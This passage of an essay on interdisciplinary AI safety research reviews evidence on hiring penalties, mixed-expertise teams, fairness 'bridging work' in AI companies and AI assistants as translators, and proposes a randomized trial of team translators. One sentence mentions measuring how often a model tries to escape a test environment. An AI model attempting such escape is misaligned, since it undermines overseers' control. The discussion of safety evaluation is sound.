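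One way to distinguish the explanations is to look at people with excellent records. If judges only suspect that interdisciplinary work is weak, the penalty should shrink for people with strong records. In *Our study shows multidisciplinarity is a risky career move*, Fini reports that research with three colleagues found the opposite. The better interdisciplinary scientists performed, the more their peers penalised them, apparently because they threatened the status quo. This is hard to explain as a fair response to poor work. A less hostile explanation might be that committees expected the most successful candidates to leave for another field.

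If a university demands more of interdisciplinary candidates, the ones it hires should later do better than their colleagues. Zheng and colleagues found some sign of this. In biology and health, each 0.1 rise in a person's interdisciplinarity score was associated with 0.74 more publications ten years after the doctorate at the top 10% of universities, and 0.28 more elsewhere. The advantage was in quantity, since the papers had about the same citation impact. But people who work with several disciplines may get their names on more papers without doing more research.

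Averages can mislead here as well, so researchers looking for prejudice should compare projects just above the funding cutoff rather than all funded projects. Suppose a panel scores proposals out of 100 and funds everything that reaches 70. If interdisciplinary proposals are weaker on average, fewer of them will reach 70, but those that barely do will be as good as single-field proposals with the same score. If the panel also took off ten points for crossing fields, an interdisciplinary proposal would have to deserve 80 to get funded, so those that barely succeeded would later outperform single-field projects with the same final score.

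They would also need to measure success fairly. If the reviewers' disciplines also control the journals, an excellent interdisciplinary project might get few citations, and the comparison would make prejudiced reviewers look accurate.

AI safety funders could run a more direct test by sending every proposal to two panels, one of specialists and one of people who have worked across the relevant fields, and funding a random selection of those on which the panels disagreed. Several years later, AI developers and regulators could judge which projects had been useful, without knowing which panel had supported them. If the projects that only the second panel supported did as well as those that only the specialists supported, the specialists would have been wrong to reject them. A funder that makes many small grants could afford this more easily than a national research council, because it would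 lose less money on each bad grant.

Neither prejudice against breadth nor weaker work explains the hiring evidence very well. Either one should hurt a candidate in any department, but the penalty at top universities was concentrated among people who applied within their original field. Zheng and colleagues also found that departments tended to hire people about as interdisciplinary as their existing staff, and that staff at the highest-ranked universities were less interdisciplinary than those elsewhere. So departments may mostly be hiring for fit. For example, a law school that needs someone to teach contracts can turn down a lawyer who studies AI agents without thinking less of her research.

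If fit is the main obstacle, a job designed for her combination of skills would help her more than fairer reviewers would. The Institute for Law & AI offers such jobs, and a university could create one shared by its law school and computer science department. The departments would have to agree in advance on how to judge her for tenure. Otherwise she might have to meet both sets of criteria in full, which would leave her worse off than a specialist in either field.

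## What makes mixed-expertise teams succeed or fail

Few people can build a career in both law and machine learning, so most questions that need both will go to teams whose members each know one. Some of these teams will integrate what their members know. Others will write a separate chapter for each discipline, or disband before they write anything.

*The Science and Practice of Team Science* (2025), a research review by the US National Academies, calls teams that cross disciplines, organisations or long distances "particularly effective", with more output and greater scientific impact. But it found little research on science teams themselves, and much of its advice comes from studies of businesses, hospitals and other organisations.

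The committee cites one review from 2018 for the claim about effectiveness. The National Academies also note that evaluations of science teams tend to count publications. A team that broke up before publishing would rarely appear in such data, so successes are probably easier to see than failures.

### Advice borrowed from other kinds of team

The committee's main recommendations differ in whom the researchers studied:

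| Advice | Whom the evidence comes from | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the team's size to the task | Scientists | Small teams produce more innovative work, while large ones develop existing ideas |
| Think before adding members | Scientists | Newcomers reduce the citation impact of small teams more than that of large ones |
| Include both men and women | Scientists | Mixed teams write more novel and more cited papers |
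| Write a charter | Mostly students and other non-scientists | Communication and satisfaction improve, but performance usually doesn't improve directly |
| Hold debriefs | Mostly non-scientists, including military and medical teams | Performance improves by about 25% |
| Train and support leaders | Mostly other organisations | Inspiring leaders tend to have more creative, better-performing teams |

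A charter is a written agreement on who will do what and how the team will settle disputes, such as those over authorship. In a debrief, members compare what they intended with what happened and decide what to change. The best evidence on scientists is about who should be on a team, while most of the evidence on how a team should work comes from research on other groups.

Debriefs might not work as well for researchers. A surgical team knows within hours whether an operation went well, but a team studying AI liability may wait years to learn whether a court accepts its argument. On the other hand, the National Academies report that debriefs help most when a task is complex and has no built-in feedback, as is true of a lot of AI safety research. Debriefs also take little time, since sessions of up to 20 minutes seem to work best for teams.

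Training scientists to collaborate has had modest results. One study compared early-career researchers who attended an "innovation lab", a workshop for inventing joint projects, with others who took part in their institute's normal activities. The workshop increased people's intention to apply for grants, but made little or no difference to their attitudes or research output. In another study, academics who attended two half-day sessions felt readier to collaborate and trusted one another more, but they were no clearer about their team's roles and goals.

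Research on group discussion has found that groups tend to discuss what everybody already knows and neglect what only one member knows. This is especially bad for a mixed team, because its members are there for what the others don't know. Suppose a lawyer knows that a court would want an AI agent's activity logs, and an engineer knows that the company deletes them after 30 days. The team has a serious problem, but nobody will notice it unless one of them mentions a fact that seems too routine to bring up.

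The committee suggests treating a planning meeting as a problem to solve rather than a choice between opinions, which makes people more likely to share what only they know. It also recommends a shared glossary. To a lawyer, an "agent" is someone who owes duties to the person they act for, whereas an engineer may use the word for any program that plans and acts. A team that hasn't noticed the difference could agree on a sentence that its members interpret differently.

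A mixed team can communicate well and still let one discipline make all the decisions, a problem the committee calls "disciplinary capture". If the engineers choose the question, the data and the measure of success before they invite a lawyer, the lawyer can only comment on decisions they have already made.

The National Academies say that much of the evidence for best practices in science teams is "anecdotal or correlational". This is partly because studying a team usually requires all its members to take part, and scientists are busy, belong to several teams and often distrust surveys and interviews. The National Academies add that funders pay for research done by teams and for studies of teams in general, but rarely for studies of science teams.

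### Distance costs more than discipline

The committee's claim about effectiveness combines three kinds of boundary: between disciplines, between organisations and between places. In studies that separate them, the results for working across organisations and places are less favourable.

Cummings and Kiesler (2003), in *Coordination and Success in Multidisciplinary Scientific Collaborations*, examined 62 projects funded by the US National Science Foundation. Projects with more disciplines did about as well as those with fewer, but projects whose lead researchers came from more universities had significantly worse coordination and reported fewer positive outcomes. Bringing people together in person reduced the problem only somewhat.

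Cummings and Kiesler (2007), in *Coordination costs and project outcomes in multi-university collaborations*, repeated the work with 491 projects. Two activities in particular predicted whether a project would produce new knowledge, tools and trained students: dividing responsibility for tasks and passing knowledge between investigators. Projects with more universities did less of this coordination and had fewer outcomes, and the lack of coordination statistically explained the shortfall. So distance both added hours of coordination and led people to skip coordination that the project needed.

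The result on disciplines may be a little too favourable. All these projects had won funding, and at least in Australia, proposals that combine distant fields win less often. If American reviewers also favour such proposals less, the multidisciplinary projects that were funded may have been better than average to begin with. The investigators also reported their own outcomes, and people rarely report that their own project failed.

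Both studies predate routine video calls, which have made it much easier to meet. The committee nevertheless found a consensus that science teams work better face to face, especially when solving problems or building trust.

In AI safety, collaborators from different disciplines often also work for different organisations. The engineers who understand a model may work for the company that built it, while the lawyer who studies it works at a university. She may need to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the test results, and her co-authors' employer may want to approve the paper. If the collaboration fails, people may blame the difference between law and engineering when it actually failed because the lawyer never saw the data. A few weeks in the same office at the start might help such a team more than a course on interdisciplinary communication.

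### How different the members should be

Researchers often expect teams to learn most when their members' knowledge differs moderately, because people with the same training have little to teach one another and people with nothing in common struggle to understand each other.

A simple model shows why. Let d be the distance between two people, from 0 (identical knowledge) to 1 (nothing in common). Suppose the amount each could learn from the other is d, and the share they manage to explain is 1 − d. Then

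learning = d(1 − d)

This peaks at 0.25 when d = 0.5. At d = 0.9 it is only 0.09, because the two have a lot to teach each other but can explain very little of it.

The best distance depends on how well the team can translate. If a good translator halves what the pair loses in explanation, learning becomes d(1 − d/2). At d = 0.9, learning is then about 0.5, more than five times as much as before, and the most distant pairs learn the most. So we can't tell from a study of teams without translators how a team with one would do.

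In *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams*, Boudreau and Kaushik (2024) tested the effect of distance by randomly assigning 872 students and graduates of one university to 218 teams of four. The participants came from eight fields, including business, computer science, engineering, humanities and law. Each team had three weeks to design a game that combined digital play with physical objects or places, as Pokémon Go does, and the best three teams shared $15,000. Twelve senior executives scored each design out of ten without knowing who had made it.

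Teams with a moderate mix of fields produced designs that scored about one point higher for quality than those of teams whose members all came from one field or all from different ones. Among designs of equal quality, though, the more mixed teams had more novel ideas.

Boudreau and Kaushik measured the mix with the *Blau index*, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each field. A team of four has only five possible scores:

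| Team | Blau index |
|---|---|
| Four from one field | 0 |
| Three from one field, one from another | 0.375 |
| Two from each of two fields | 0.5 |
| Two from one field, one from each of two others | 0.625 |
| Four from different fields | 0.75 |

Teams with two pairs have the middle score, and they did best, provided both pairs came from fields relevant to the task. Two pairs helped more than twice as much as one. A single member from any field had no detectable effect. The researchers could explain about a quarter of the variation between teams. Having pairs accounted for 54% of that explained variation, or roughly 13% of the total, and the overall mix of fields accounted for only about 6%, or 1.5% of the total.

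Having a second specialist may help because the two can check each other's reasoning, work out a view together and support each other when the others disagree. Boudreau and Kaushik think pairs helped teams make sense of the task and start work quickly. Part of the effect may simply be that balanced teams finished, since a team that submitted nothing or an incomplete design scored zero.

This result should worry any AI company that expects one lawyer or one ethicist to change the work of a team of engineers. A second lawyer might make more difference than the first. But the experiment lasted only three weeks, and over a longer period a team made up of two pairs could split into opposing subgroups. The National Academies cite research in which teams that split into subgroups had more conflict, shared less information and performed worse.

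Lawyers, natural scientists and people from health or the humanities brought no direct benefit to these teams, but designing a game doesn't require much law. Law would be relevant to a project on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. The finding is evidence against adding a philosopher to a team that builds monitoring software only for the sake of diversity, but not against adding one when the team has a philosophical question.

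### Breadth inside members or between them

Boudreau and Kaushik assigned each person one main field, so their experiment can't show whether a team does better with broad members or with specialists who differ from one another. *Sails and Anchors* (Pelletier and Wirtz, 2023) distinguishes between these two kinds of team in about 2.1 million biomedical papers from 2000 to 2005.

Pelletier and Wirtz used software to place each earlier paper in a space, based on its text, so that similar papers were close together. They measured an author's breadth by how far apart that author's papers from the previous five years were, and the distance between team members by how far their papers were from each other's. They then compared each paper's novelty and citations with those of other papers in the same field and year. They measured novelty in five ways, mostly by how unusual a paper's combination of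 references was.

Papers were more novel the greater the distance between team members, throughout the range. A paper's predicted novelty rank was between 7 and 17 percentile points higher for the most distant teams than for the least distant, depending on the measure. Citations peaked at a middling distance, as the theory predicts, but the estimates imply that the whole curve covers only about 1.2 percentile points, so missing the peak would make little difference to a team.

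Breadth inside members worked differently. Pelletier and Wirtz called the broadest tenth of authors "exploratory" and those below the median "exploitative", which here means roughly the same as specialist. If b is the share of a team in the first group and s the share in the second, their estimate for one of the novelty measures is

change in novelty rank = −16.6b + 2.7s + 29.8bs

in percentile points, compared with a team whose members all fall in between. For a team of five, this gives:

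| Team | Change in novelty rank |
|---|---|
| Five specialists | +2.7 |
| One broad member, four specialists | +3.6 |
| Two broad members, three specialists | +2.1 |
| One broad member, one specialist, three in between | −1.6 |
| Five broad members | −16.6 |

Pelletier and Wirtz argue that the best mixed-expertise teams have one generalist among specialists. They think generalists suggest unusual combinations and specialists work out which are worth pursuing. However, their data are much stronger evidence against teams made up entirely of generalists than for including one. Replacing one of five specialists with a generalist gains less than one percentile point, while replacing all five loses 19. On two of the five novelty measures, generalists lowered novelty however many specialists the team had.

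These are correlations, and "broad" means broad within the life sciences. An author's earlier papers also reflect their co-authors' knowledge, so a narrow statistician who has helped many different laboratories could count as broad. That may be less of a flaw than it seems, because such a person has had a lot of practice explaining statistics to other scientists.

Cao, Pan and Evans (2025), in *Subjective Perspectives within Learned Representations Predict High-Impact Innovation*, also distinguish two kinds of team diversity, but both are differences between members. *Background diversity* is how far apart the members' past work is, and *perspective diversity* is how much they approach the new project from different directions. Across scientific papers, patents, start-ups, films and Wikipedia articles, teams with more perspective diversity and less background diversity were more successful.

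Perspective diversity is like the angle between two researchers' lines of sight to a project. If they stand 2 km apart and the project is 1 km from the midpoint between them, at a right angle to the line that joins them, the angle is 90 degrees. If the project is 5 km from the midpoint, the angle is only about 23 degrees, although the researchers are no further apart. High perspective diversity may therefore partly mean that a team has chosen a project close to what its members already know. Cao and colleagues also found that the successful teams drew more on expertise their members shared and strayed less into subjects that were new to all of them. This fits the earlier finding that researchers who move far from their previous work face a penalty even when they collaborate.

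Law and machine learning are far apart, so these results suggest choosing a lawyer who has already read some machine learning, an engineer who has dealt with regulators, and a question that lies between their subjects.

Cao and colleagues also used contribution statements from 89,575 papers to examine what each author did. People who brought a new perspective were more likely to have come up with ideas or drafted the paper. Those who brought only a different background were more likely to have done marginal tasks such as editing. The same person could have a central role in one team and a marginal one in another. The cause could run either way, since someone who joins after the others have settled the question has little left to do except edit. In either case, a team leader has good reason to invite people from other fields, such as lawyers, before choosing the question.

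### Translating inside AI companies

*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews and design workshops with 23 people who work on AI products, in a range of roles at 17 companies. Participants often did the translating, or "bridging work", themselves because colleagues in other roles understood fairness differently, disagreed about what it meant for a particular product, or wanted different evidence.

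This work was largely invisible to their employers. Where companies gave fairness little money and few incentives, people attached it to tasks their colleagues already had to do, such as privacy assessments, or expressed it in the metrics engineers were used to. They worried that these tactics compromised the work. For example, a designer who learns that people with strong accents give up on a voice assistant might report this as a difference in error rates. The engineers can then reduce the error rate without learning that some users gave up because they felt humiliated.

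*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They had trouble getting attention in companies organised around launching products, and could not easily express ethical problems in the metrics that companies reward. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising a problem could be personally risky, especially for people from marginalised groups.

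Both studies rely on what a fairly small number of people said about their own work, and neither compares companies that reward translators with companies that don't. But their accounts fit Cummings and Kiesler's data, in which passing knowledge between colleagues predicted a project's success. These companies were leaving that work to whoever cared enough to do it unpaid. A team charter could fix part of this by listing translation as a task and stating who will do it and for how many hours.

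Safety teams may have an easier time than fairness teams. Engineers already accept measures of some safety problems, such as how often a model tries to escape from a test environment. Several AI companies have also promised to run safety tests before releasing a model, which gives lawyers and policy specialists an official process to join. That process could still fail in the way the fairness workers feared if the team reports only what is easy to count.

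### AI assistants as translators

A lawyer who doesn't understand an engineer can now ask a language model to explain. The National Academies list several uses of AI in science teams, including finding experts, translating speech and summarising meetings, but offer little evidence on whether these uses improve the teams' research.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment, which studied 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. The researchers randomly assigned them to work on a real product problem alone or in a pair, with or without an AI assistant. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better each group's solutions were than those of people who worked alone without AI.

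| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 0.37 |
| A pair | 0.24 | 0.39 |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. People in research and development tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones, but both groups produced more balanced proposals when they used AI.

The second person added 0.24 without AI but only 0.02 with it, so on average the assistant supplied most of what a colleague from the other field would have contributed. The models were much weaker than today's. If AI safety were similar, an engineer with a good assistant could handle many routine questions without a lawyer.

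A balanced proposal can still be wrong, however. Judges can rate an idea for a new cleaning product by reading it, but reading a plausible legal argument may not reveal that it depends on a case a higher court has overruled. An engineer who relied on that argument would be trespassing, in Ballantyne's sense. An assistant also answers only the questions people ask it, and in the deleted logs example, neither the lawyer nor the engineer knew there was anything to ask. An assistant that had read all the team's documents might point out the conflict, which would be more useful than explaining terms on request.

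Results from Cao and colleagues hint that language models alone don't remove the problem of distance. They simulated 240 research teams of three AI agents, each given the profile of a real scientist. The agents discussed a topic and wrote a paper over 20 rounds. Teams whose members had very different backgrounds again tended to do worse, even though all three agents in a team ran on the same model and so had access to the same knowledge. This is weak evidence about how people would work with an assistant, though, because the agents were playing roles and another language model graded their papers.

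An AI assistant may be most useful for preparation. A lawyer who has spent a week asking a model about reinforcement learning understands more of her engineering colleagues' field before they meet, and can use their time for the questions the model answered badly. The human translator would then spend less time explaining vocabulary and more time judging which disagreements matter and persuading people to act on them. The fairness workers found this persuasion hard, and an assistant can't do much about a company that rewards only launches.

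### Assigning translators at random

None of this research shows what happens when an AI safety team gains a boundary-spanning member. Teams that already have one may differ in other ways, since a well-run organisation is more likely both to hire such a person and to succeed. Randomly assigning boundary-spanning members to teams would remove that problem.

Suppose a funder has a list of projects that need both law and machine learning. Each gets two lawyers and two engineers, and chance decides who the fifth member is:

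- another specialist, with no special duties
- another specialist, who has one paid day a week to explain each side's work to the other
- a generalist researcher who has worked in both fields, with the same paid day

Comparing the first two groups would show whether the role helps, and comparing the last two would show whether the person in it needs to know both fields. All the teams could use AI assistants, as they would in real life, so the trial would measure what a human translator adds beyond what the assistants provide.

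A study needs about 15.7/e² teams per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of e standard deviations between two groups. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 63 teams per group, or 189 teams and 945 people across the three groups. Detecting a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 250 teams per group, or more than 3,700 people in total. AI safety's research programmes expect to train fewer people than that in 2026, so a one-year study could realistically look only for the larger effect.

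Those programmes would be a good place to run the trial, because many of them already match people to projects. Their participants are mostly early in their careers, so the results might not apply to a lawyer who has advised companies for 20 years. A funder could add experienced teams by making participation in the trial a condition of its grants. The National Academies already recommend that funders require the teams they support to plan an evaluation of their own work.

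Expert judges could rate the finished projects blind, as in the proposed trial of generalists and specialists. The researchers could also measure translation. They would give one lawyer and one engineer in each team separate facts that matter only when combined, like the rule on evidence and the deleted logs, and check whether the final report mentions the conflict. This would show within weeks whether team members were sharing knowledge across fields, long before anyone could tell whether the research had made an AI system safer.

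Halfway through, the funder could remove the translators from a randomly chosen half of their teams. If those teams kept exchanging knowledge as well as the others, a translator could help one team get started and then move to the next, and AI safety would need fewer translators.
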